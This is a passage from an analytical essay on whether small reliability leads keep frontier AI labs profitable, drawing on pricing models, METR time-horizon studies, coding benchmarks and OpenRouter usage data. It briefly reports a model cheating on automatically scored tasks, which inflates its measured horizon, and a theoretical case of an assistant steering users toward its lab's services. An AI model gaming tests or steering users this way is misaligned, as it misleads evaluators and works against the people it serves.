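Open-weight models do more damage to the leader's profit. Companies running the same open-weight model compete its price down towards the running cost, as the 99.4% rival cut its price in the pricing example, but they don't have to recover the cost of training it. The leader can't wait for these companies to run out of money, because someone else can always run the same model, so it can only hope that nobody pays to train the next one.

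According to the pricing article from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), users who get little value from AI will take the cheap open model, while those who get the most will stay with the premium one. The article recommends that the leader respond by cutting prices for the people in between, who might otherwise leave or divide their work between the two. Companies that don't publish their models also compete with the leader on price. Alderson, in *Winners and losers in the coming AI margin collapse (part 2)*, notes that xAI priced Grok 4.5 at $6 per million output tokens, close to the price of the open-weight GLM 5.2.

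Finally, a lead can lose its value because every model is good enough. The next table shows a leader that always makes half as many mistakes as its rival, on the same 100-step job with the same $2 running cost.

| Leader's accuracy per step | Rival's accuracy per step | Leader's profit per job |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99.0% | $14.92 |
| 99.75% | 99.5% | $27.65 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | $13.80 |
| 99.99% | 99.98% | $1.58 |

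The lead is worth most in the second row, after the rival has become useful. By the last row, both models complete at least 98% of the jobs, so there is little left to improve. Buyers would probably have stopped checking by then, which makes each remaining failure more expensive. Even so, with the costs from the last section, the lead would be worth only $3.94.

However, the models in the last row complete about 90% and 82% of 1,000-step jobs. If the stakes are ten times as high as on the 100-step job, the lead is worth $138. Saturation is therefore mainly a problem for a leader whose customers have a fixed set of tasks.

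### What keeps a lead going

Suppose the rival has caught up at 99.5% and charges $2 per job, but a firm would have to spend $10,000 on rewriting prompts and running new tests to switch to its model. The firm does 1,000 jobs a month and expects to reconsider in six months, when newer models will be out. Spread over 6,000 jobs, the switching cost is $1.67 per job, so the old leader can charge up to $3.67 and keep the customer. A firm with ten times as many jobs and the same switching cost would pay at most 17 cents extra per job to stay. So unless switching costs grow with use, the largest customers are the least locked in. Frequent releases help the old leader a little, because a firm that expects to reconsider soon has less time to recover the cost of switching.

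A lab can try to raise the switching cost. Alderson suspects that frontier labs will stop selling direct access to their best models and offer them only inside managed platforms, where the lab controls the software around the model. The customer then couldn't replace the model without replacing the whole system. This would also make it harder for other companies to train their own models on the leader's outputs, which is one way followers catch up.

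Many labs also sell finished products, such as coding agents, that compete with products from their own API customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses how such a lab might favour its own product by giving competitors slower responses, shorter context limits or fewer features. An assistant might also steer its users towards the lab's own services. In Besanson's model, the lab degrades the service more when users care more about quality and when its own product is more profitable. It does so less when it charges competitors more for access, presumably because it then loses more by driving their customers away. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show that any lab does this. The tactic also depends on already having a lead, since a company that gets poor service could otherwise switch to an equally good model from another lab.

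Usage data might help a leader improve faster than its rivals. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of web search, where more searches led to better results, which led to more searches, and Google beat Microsoft. They doubt this will happen with AI in general. The most useful data is usually on the customer's own servers, and business contracts often stop the lab from training on it. The labs are also much closer in scale than Google and Microsoft were.

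They think coding might be an exception. Alderson's explanation is that a company running a coding agent can see which edits programmers accept, which they reject and where the model gets stuck. He believes xAI bought the coding company Cursor partly for this data.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also expect user data to help, but not to be the main source of improvement. They cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if additional data quickly becomes much less useful. The leader may then gain little from more data while its rival still learns a lot from each new customer.

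A lead might also grow through research. A lab with profits can pay for more computing power and more researchers. A lab with a better model can also use it to build the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop." If better AI lets the leader do research 10% faster than its rival, the leader gains 1.2 months of progress each year. Its lead grows if the rival makes up less than that by copying published ideas or learning from the leader's products. So even a modest advantage in research speed could matter more in the long run than a large profit margin.

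This loop is weaker when the leader sells its best model, since rivals can use that model in their own research. The leader can strengthen the loop by keeping the model to itself for some months, but it gives up sales. Research could also get harder faster than AI speeds it up, and then a better model wouldn't be enough to widen the lead. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* leaves out the feedback loop. If the effect is large, training runs that look too expensive by the paper's calculation could still be worthwhile because they help develop the next AI model.

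### Does the best model capture the value?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the labs are making the wrong bet by spending hundreds of billions of dollars to have the most capable model. In their view, the labs' customers can leave at any time, while their suppliers face hardly any competition. They argue that the best models differ little in capability, so competition passes most of the value on to users. They also expect gains for chipmakers and for companies that are good at reorganising their work around AI. Figures they cite project that AI chips will take 60% of the output of the chipmaker TSMC's N3 production process in 2026 and 90% in 2027.

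The same 0.1-point lead can be worth $9.27 per job or almost nothing, depending on the job, so a small gap between models doesn't mean the lead is worth little. It's also unclear whether followers can keep up. Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves say that Meta and xAI struggle to stay at the frontier despite "almost unlimited resources." A reader who had helped write a proposal for a public European AI lab replied that Chinese open models were falling further behind, citing a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. He added that the developers' own test results had made the gap look smaller than it was.

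The leader can pass some increases in chip costs on to its buyers in full. If a shortage raised the running cost of both models in the pricing example from $2 to $7, a leader with a 99.4% rival could raise its price from $11.27 to $16.27 and still earn $9.27 per job. Its profit per job would start to fall only when the running cost passed $7.65, at which point the rival's model would no longer be worth running. Chipmakers can still take some of the leader's profit through the cost of training, or by charging it more than they charge its rival.

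The essay is right, though, that a valuable product isn't necessarily profitable. In the example, the buyer keeps a third of the $16.92 even when the leader's lead is intact. As the rival catches up, the buyer's share grows at the leader's expense.

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the demand side in *When will language models be good enough?*, which borrows a comparison with aircraft. Planes got faster for decades, and in the 1960s many people expected supersonic travel to come next. But airliners today are much like the Boeing 747, because halving flight times wasn't worth the extra cost and noise. Raffel suggests that language models could similarly stop improving once they are good enough for most purposes.

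Raffel describes a programmer who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small fault in a web page. The model built a system for taking screenshots before changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done better. He also reports that open-weight models that run on ordinary hardware are approaching the usefulness of the best coding models of late 2025.

Aircraft may be a poor analogy for AI models. A plane that flies twice as fast still takes the same passengers to the same place, but a model with half the error rate can do jobs twice as long. Alderson, who shares much of Raffel's view, worries that today's cheap models may not stay good enough. A new generation could change how people work, as coding agents did after chatbots, and make them look obsolete. Raffel's argument seems strongest for everyday questions and small repairs.

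Another argument against lasting leads starts from the technology. Gundlach and colleagues compare the best models with a "meek" model trained each year on a fixed budget of $1,000. Better chips and algorithms make each training dollar go about 3.9 times as far every year for both. The developer of the best model also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year.

They measure quality by training loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With computing power C, the loss is

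1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore removes 30% of the loss above the floor of 1.7. At first the big spender pulls ahead. After about three years, the gap starts to close even though the big spender's spending advantage keeps growing, because both models are getting close to the floor. In the long run the gap shrinks by about a fifth each year. Under an older estimate of how loss falls with computing power, the gap starts to close after about ten years.

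Gundlach and colleagues present mixed evidence. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came close to the best models at any price. But when they compared open models of a fixed size with the best models, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. They also warn that their model may not apply when AI learns through trial and error or from data generated by other models, since it then does more than imitate human text. This warning matters because labs now use both methods heavily.

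Even if capabilities do converge, profits may not even out for some time. Gundlach and colleagues find that a leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct steps in a row. The effect is sharper in the pricing example, where a lead of 99.9% to 99.8% is worth $13.80 per job and an equally large lead of 99.5% to 99.4% is worth $9.27. Capabilities therefore have to converge quite far before profits fall noticeably for the leader in a market for long jobs.

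The market's history so far gives some support to both sides. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In blind comparisons, users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Yet OpenAI was far ahead in users and revenue, which suggests that some customers are slow to leave even when the alternatives are about as good.

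*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The paper's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. The paper calls the result moderately concentrated, but US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines count anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The four largest firms still had 81% of the market.

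Korinek and Vipra warn that fierce competition can come before a monopoly. Many online platforms lost money for years while competing for users, until most gave up and the survivors could raise their prices. AI labs don't have the same network effects, since one person's use of a chatbot does little to make it more useful to others. But the cost of training a frontier model is rising quickly, so a market of a given size can support fewer labs over time. The market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra don't know whether it will grow faster than training costs. If training costs grow faster, some labs will have to drop out or settle for being a follower, and concentration should start to rise again. There should be room for more labs if the market grows faster, unless Shaked and Sutton's limit on the number of firms applies.

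## What controlled tests show about small reliability gaps

In the 100-step example, which assumed that each step fails independently, a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy per step determined whether a model was worth using. Tests of real models give a better idea of how success rates fall as tasks get longer, and so of how much a few months' lead matters on a long task.

### Time horizons

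The best-known tests of this kind come from METR. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knows the code would often be quicker.

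*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore about 50% ahead of o3 for a buyer who accepted a 50% success rate, and 25% ahead for one who needed 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 is a more extreme case. According to Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, its 50% horizon of nearly five hours was METR's highest at the time, but its 80% result was only average.

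The 80% figures are rather fragile, though. METR first gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that these were about 55 and 20 minutes by March 2026, a month in which METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

For the newest models, the trend in task length is better known than the 80% horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

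At that pace, a lab three months ahead of its rival has a model that can do tasks about 1.8 times as long with the same success rate. The table shows what that lead means for buyers with tasks of a fixed length, assuming both models' curves are as steep as the one through GPT-5's two horizons.

| Leader's success rate | Rival's success rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98.4% |
| 93% | 89% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 10% | 6.5% |

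The two models perform almost the same on short tasks, and both usually fail on very long ones. The lead is largest in between, at 12 percentage points. But a small gap can matter on short tasks if errors are expensive. The 93% and 89% models fall on either side of the invoice firm's 90.9% threshold, and the 98.4% model fails 1.6 times as often as the 99% one.

### How far is it from 50% to 99%?

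Many buyers need a model to be right far more than 80% of the time, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, according to its January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026). Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

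So the 99% horizon has to come from extending a curve beyond the data, and the answer depends heavily on which curve. The simplest is the one that Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted to METR's results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. This is the independent-steps formula rⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as its half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The horizon for any success rate p is

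50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If all of them double every 3.6 months, then in about 22 months models will succeed 99% of the time at tasks they can do half of the time today.

Ord thought a constant failure rate fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Hamilton (2026) tried a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, κ, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result and withdrew his hypothesis.

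The next table compares the three curves for GPT-5. All of them pass through its 50% horizon, and the last two also pass through its 80% horizon.

| Success rate the buyer needs | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 min | 137 min | 137 min |
| 80% | 44 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min | 8 min |
| 99% | 2 min | 29 sec | 14 sec |

With either of the better-fitting curves, a buyer who needed 90% reliability could have given GPT-5 only tasks of under ten minutes, although its headline horizon was more than two hours. The 99% figures are little more than guesses, and Ord calls them "deeply uncertain." The curves disagree even more when they are fitted to all of METR's results instead of to two points. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives. Neither curve is clearly better,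 since each fit better for seven of the language models that Hamilton compared.

That uncertainty matters for the threshold argument because a leader could charge the highest prices to the buyers whose errors are most expensive. These tests don't yet show how long a task the leading model can do for those buyers, or how far behind its rivals are.

### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

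If an agent became less likely to fail as it went along, long jobs would be easier than the independent-steps formula suggests. But a falling average failure rate doesn't show this, because the average can fall even when the rate for each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of ten hours. About 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 7% of those still going fail in the tenth, because nearly all attempts at the hard tasks have failed by then.

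Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Any Weibull curve with a κ below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or even rising ones. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant rate, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than for most of the models that Hamilton tested. (Ord had mentioned the same possibility in a footnote to his first analysis.)

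Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If each task has a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding twice at the one-hour task should be more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no evidence of falling rates. The main analysis suggested rising rates for nine of the ten most capable models in the newer data. It suggested them for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, so the case for rising rates is also weak.

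Another weakness of the test is its assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next step. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times as 24-step tasks and eight times as the first half of 48-step tasks. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but only 573 of 800 at the long one, although those steps were identical. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points worse at the first 48 steps when the task had 96.

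Much of the difference came from the longer list of numbers in the instructions, which made it harder for the model to do work it could otherwise do. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate fell to the level of a short task. This supports splitting a job in half and checking each half, as in the earlier example. However, these were small models doing artificial sums, and the result may not hold for METR's coding tasks.

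The independent-steps formula underestimates success rates when mistakes cluster in hard jobs, and overestimates them when steps get harder in longer jobs. A lab's half-point lead on single steps could therefore produce a larger or smaller lead on a 100-step job than the formula predicts.

### The same task, several times

A 50% success rate could mean that a model succeeds on each task half the time, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks. METR's repeated runs fall between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

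The pattern holds more widely. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that, across every combination of model and task in METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Merlet Echavarría (2026), also summarised by Zhao, found that the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which a model had an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. It would have been four times as long if the failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, and the two lengths would have been equal if models always or never succeeded at a given task.

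This makes it more valuable for a buyer to recognise the tasks that suit a model, and it makes retries less useful.

Consistency also affects how much the differences between buyers' thresholds matter. If a new model always succeeds at a task that earlier models always failed, a firm with a threshold of 24% and one with a threshold of 90.9% would both start using it when it is released. Differences in the cost of errors and checks would then spread out demand less than the earlier examples suggested. But METR reruns exactly the same task, and few businesses have the same job twice. The invoice firm has a thousand different invoices, and it cares about the average success rate across all of them.

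The same data contain one more hint of bunching. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it climbs fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A model near the level these tasks require would have needed only a small improvement to become useful for a wide range of short coding tasks almost at once. Frontier models passed that range some time ago, and the data show no similar plateau for longer tasks.

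### Whether a user would accept the work

METR mostly scores tasks automatically, and a model can pass an automatic test with work that no buyer would want. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

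*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, describes a test that tries to measure something closer to what a customer wants. Experienced open-source developers set tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They write criteria for whether they would merge the model's code (accept it into the project). The code has to work, follow the project's conventions, and deal with problems that the instructions don't mention, such as a second copy of the same bug. Code that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

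FrontierCode 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Cognition ran the same eight models on both, and published these scores in October 2026:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
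| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.7 points on the older version to 27.8 on the newer one. The best model scored about a quarter more than the worst on the older version, and more than two and a half times as much on the newer one. This is consistent with small differences between models mattering more on long, demanding work.

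However, most of the widening was between second and third place, where the gap grew from 3.3 to 14.2 points. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed within 2.7 points of each other. A buyer who needs code of this quality has two plausible suppliers, and each limits what the other can charge. These results fit a market with two leaders better than one in which a single lab takes almost everything.

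Ordinary benchmarks can make good models look even closer in ability. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an automatically scored test of command-line work, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0. Two successive models from one lab aren't a fair substitute for rival models, but scores this high leave little room for any better model to stand out.

The wider spread of scores on FrontierCode 2.0 comes partly from its design. Version 1.1 and version 2.0 both test whether maintainers would accept the code, so this standard alone can't explain the difference. But version 2.0 has 43% more essential criteria, and a model that fails one can lose its whole score for the task. This separates models much as adding steps to a job does. Real maintainers are often more forgiving, since they can ask for a correction instead of rejecting the work.

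In a smaller test on commercial code, the best model was also far from reliable. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on ten tasks from private company codebases, with 80 runs for each combination. Fable 5.1 ranked first, completing the task in 38.8% of its runs. With only ten tasks, a different choice of companies could easily have changed the ranking.

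For some tasks, no model is good enough yet, so a small lead may be worth nothing. In its November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Success and willingness to pay

All of these tests measure success, but none of the scores shows when a buyer would start to pay. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate. Even a model that succeeds may cost too much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, built a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and finance. They left out government and real estate, and they note that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

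Test scores alone don't show how many buyers a lead affects. Where the leader succeeds 50% of the time and its rival 38%, only buyers with thresholds between those figures are limited to the leader. The GDPval buyer, with a threshold of about 24%, could use either model and might choose the cheaper one. To find real thresholds, researchers would have to match test scores with records of when firms began using models for the same tasks.

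## Usage, prices and switching on model marketplaces

Labs publish little about who uses their models, so researchers mostly rely on the marketplace OpenRouter for records of actual use. Developers can send work to about 400 models through its API, and can usually switch models by changing a name in the request. OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the model, charges that company's price, and takes a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. Google recently overtook Anthropic in customer spending on OpenRouter. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reported that OpenRouter had 8 million users in May and that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy it for more than $8 billion.

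Marketplace data show what customers used and paid for across competing labs better than a lab's own records or a survey can. OpenRouter publishes daily token counts and prices for each model and licenses more detailed records to some researchers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records of 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026, which track millions of anonymous accounts from day to day.

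OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, though. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and think it over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. Many customers are start-ups building apps, and programming made up nearly half of use in late 2025. The records leave out chat subscriptions, models that companies run on their own computers, and most of what large firms buy directly from labs.

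OpenRouter's customers also seem as ready to switch as one would expect, since 70% of the users in Borri and colleagues' data had tried at least two providers. If these customers turn out to be loyal to a model, other buyers are probably even more loyal.

### What happens when a new model arrives

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that use of a new model on OpenRouter rises quickly and settles within weeks. He followed the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which differed in how much of this use was new.

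*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced this early analysis with a longer one. For each release, it plots daily tokens for the new model and the five most popular existing ones, from 20 days before the launch to 20 days after. The table includes two later releases from the paper.

| New model | Type of model | Where its use seems to have come from |
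|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | Fast and cheap, below the frontier | Mostly new use |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Frontier, strong at coding | Almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | Frontier | Unclear: it grew while DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | Frontier, strong at coding | Mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
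| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Fast and cheap, for coding | Mostly new use |

Of the five, only Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to have taken much use from rivals, and even that is doubtful because nothing changed abruptly when it came out. Other events in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could also distort these comparisons.

The release of Claude 4 Sonnet was close to a fair test of the threshold argument, because the model was better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost almost exactly the same. If many buyers had been waiting for a slightly more reliable model, total use should have jumped. Instead, existing Claude users mostly moved to the new version.

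Both releases that enlarged the market were cheap. xAI subsidised Grok Code Fast 1 heavily, and it was free on Roo Code, a popular coding app. It was the only release after which Demirer and colleagues saw total use on OpenRouter rise unusually fast. Since a price cut does little to increase the use of AI for work that needs careful checking, the added use probably came from work that people check with little effort or not at all.

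Small jumps in demand are hard to detect in total use. In Borri and colleagues' data, total use grew from 11.4 billion tokens a week to 15.6 trillion, or about 6% a week on average. The standard deviation of weekly growth was 14 percentage points for short prompts and 18 for long ones, so a release that permanently raised total use by 10% would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary week of fast growth. The data are therefore evidence against very large jumps in demand, but thousands of buyers could have crossed a threshold without visibly changing total use.

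Some of the apparently new use may also have moved from elsewhere. If an app that had been buying Gemini directly from Google switched to OpenRouter, its usage would look like new demand.

### The glass slipper

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined whether users stay with a model after trying it. Their study covers more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They had records of each request's model, time and length, but not its text.

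They propose a Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. Some valuable jobs are too hard for several generations of models, and developers try each new model on them. When a model can do the job, developers build their systems around it and have little reason to look for another. In this report's terms, customers adopt the first model to pass a job's usefulness threshold and stay with it after rivals catch up.

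The evidence comes from retention curves, for which Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month they first used it and counted how many came back in later months. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, and the figure was similar for people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Later groups left much faster. GPT-4o mini had one unusually loyal group, from its launch in July 2024, and later users tended to stop using it.

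Other models had no such group. Users of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick left at about the same rate whichever month they started, which the study attributes to neither model having been the first to solve an important problem. Some monthly groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then partly recovered. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the returning users had tried the alternatives and decided that DeepSeek suited them better.

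Even in the best groups, most users had left within five months. The curves also track users, not requests, so a developer who moves 95% of their requests to a rival still counts as retained. But someone who upgrades from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts as lost, even though Anthropic has kept the customer. The threshold argument depends more on whether customers stay with the lab than on whether they stay with one version of its model.

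The study was also written by people with a commercial interest in its conclusions, three from OpenRouter and two from the venture capital firm a16z. A marketplace benefits if readers conclude that they need many different models, which is one of the paper's main messages. The glass slipper is less convenient for OpenRouter, since it implies that customers stop shopping around. But it appeals to a venture capital firm because it suggests that a young company can win lasting customers by being first. The paper recommends that investors use retention curves to spot such companies.

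### Would the early users have stayed anyway?

Heavy users of models hear about new ones first and are more likely to still be using any given model five months later. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of heavy users and 10% of casual users come back in the fifth month, whichever model they try. If heavy users make up 60% of a model's first group of users and 20% of each later group, then 40% of the first group and 20% of each later group will come back. The retention curves would look like those for Claude 4 Sonnet, even though the model in this example suited its early users no better than its later ones.

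Claude 4 Sonnet fits this explanation well. Much of its early use came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so many of its first users were probably already regular Claude customers. The Gemini example has a different problem, because Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 and people who started in June weren't the first users. The study may have counted the final version, released that June, as a new model, but then many of its "first" users would have been moving from the preview.

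If heavy users always arrived first, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick should also have had loyal early groups. Neither did, and this is the best evidence for the glass slipper explanation. It isn't decisive, because heavy users may rush to try only the models they expect to be among the best. A model can also do well without loyal users. By the study's figures, Gemini 2.0 Flash had about two-thirds as much use as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

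Inertia is another possibility. A developer may keep using a model because nobody has looked at that part of the program for months. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studies this by looking at what happens when a lab shuts a model down and its users have to switch. Kim collected records of code changes from public projects on GitHub and matched 5,139 of them to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

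An estimated 82% of the changes came after the model had shut down, typically more than a month later. Most of these developers evidently weren't following the market. When they moved, only 8% went to a different provider, while another 16% added a second one. Developers whose program had broken were no more likely to leave their provider than the rest.

Switching models usually took little work. Programs that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six new lines of code. Those with agents or other tools needed 63, and those built on a fine-tuned model (one given extra training for the purpose) needed nearly 700. The simple programs made up 78% of the total, and for them switching seems to be about as easy as Garicano and Saa-Requejo claim. But most of these developers stayed with the same provider, and moving to a rival's model may take more work. Few developers mentioned testing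 the new model, and that could easily take more work than editing the code.

Kim's sample probably exaggerates inertia. It leaves out changes made more than 30 days before a retirement was announced, so it misses developers who had already left for something better. Many of the projects may also be hobbies. Still, the results show that developers can stay with a model, and then with its maker, without comparing it with the alternatives.

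Open-weight models show a hint of the same pattern. In the sample of requests in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models together received 32% of the requests for popular open-weight models, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 received 25%. Some users may have had good reasons to prefer the older models, but others had probably just never updated.

### Why pay ten times as much?

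Demirer and colleagues used OpenRouter data up to December 2025 and Microsoft's records of companies that bought models through its Azure cloud service between July 2023 and June 2025. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's.

They compared the prices of 152 models, measuring quality with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks. At the same measured quality, open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models, whose parameters the lab keeps private. The estimate ranges from 85% to 91% depending on which other differences the calculation allows for, and the paper's abstract rounds it to 90%. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat that figure in a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which uses only the OpenRouter data.

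Competition among sellers can explain much of the discount on open-weight models. At the end of 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten companies hosting them. Most closed models had a single seller, and when a closed model had several, they nearly always charged the same price. Open-weight models would therefore be cheaper even if buyers thought they were as good as closed ones.

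It's harder to explain why most buyers paid the higher price. The paper's chart shows the open-weight share of tokens rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December, so its introduction isn't quite right to call the share "consistently below 30%". Aubakirova and colleagues found an average of about 27% over roughly the same period. Open-weight models' share of spending must have been much smaller. If they supplied 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price, they would have accounted for only about 4% of spending.

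A usefulness threshold is one possible reason. Two models with the same average score may differ on the particular job a buyer needs done, and even a small difference on that job could make the cheaper model useless to that buyer. Demirer and colleagues mention other reasons, such as privacy concerns, a weaker reputation and less customer support. A company that worries about sending its data to an unfamiliar host would pay for a closed model even if both models were equally reliable.

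The under-30% figure is now out of date. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) reports CNBC's finding that Chinese models had supplied at least 30% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in every week since early February 2026, peaking at 46%. The Chinese models were priced 60–90% below their US competitors. Axios reported that by August the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open, and Anthropic had none in the top ten.

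*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of closed models from the four top US labs also grew on OpenRouter after R1 came out in January 2025, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Most of the growth in cheap models therefore seems to have come from additional use, although some of that use might otherwise have gone to the closed labs.

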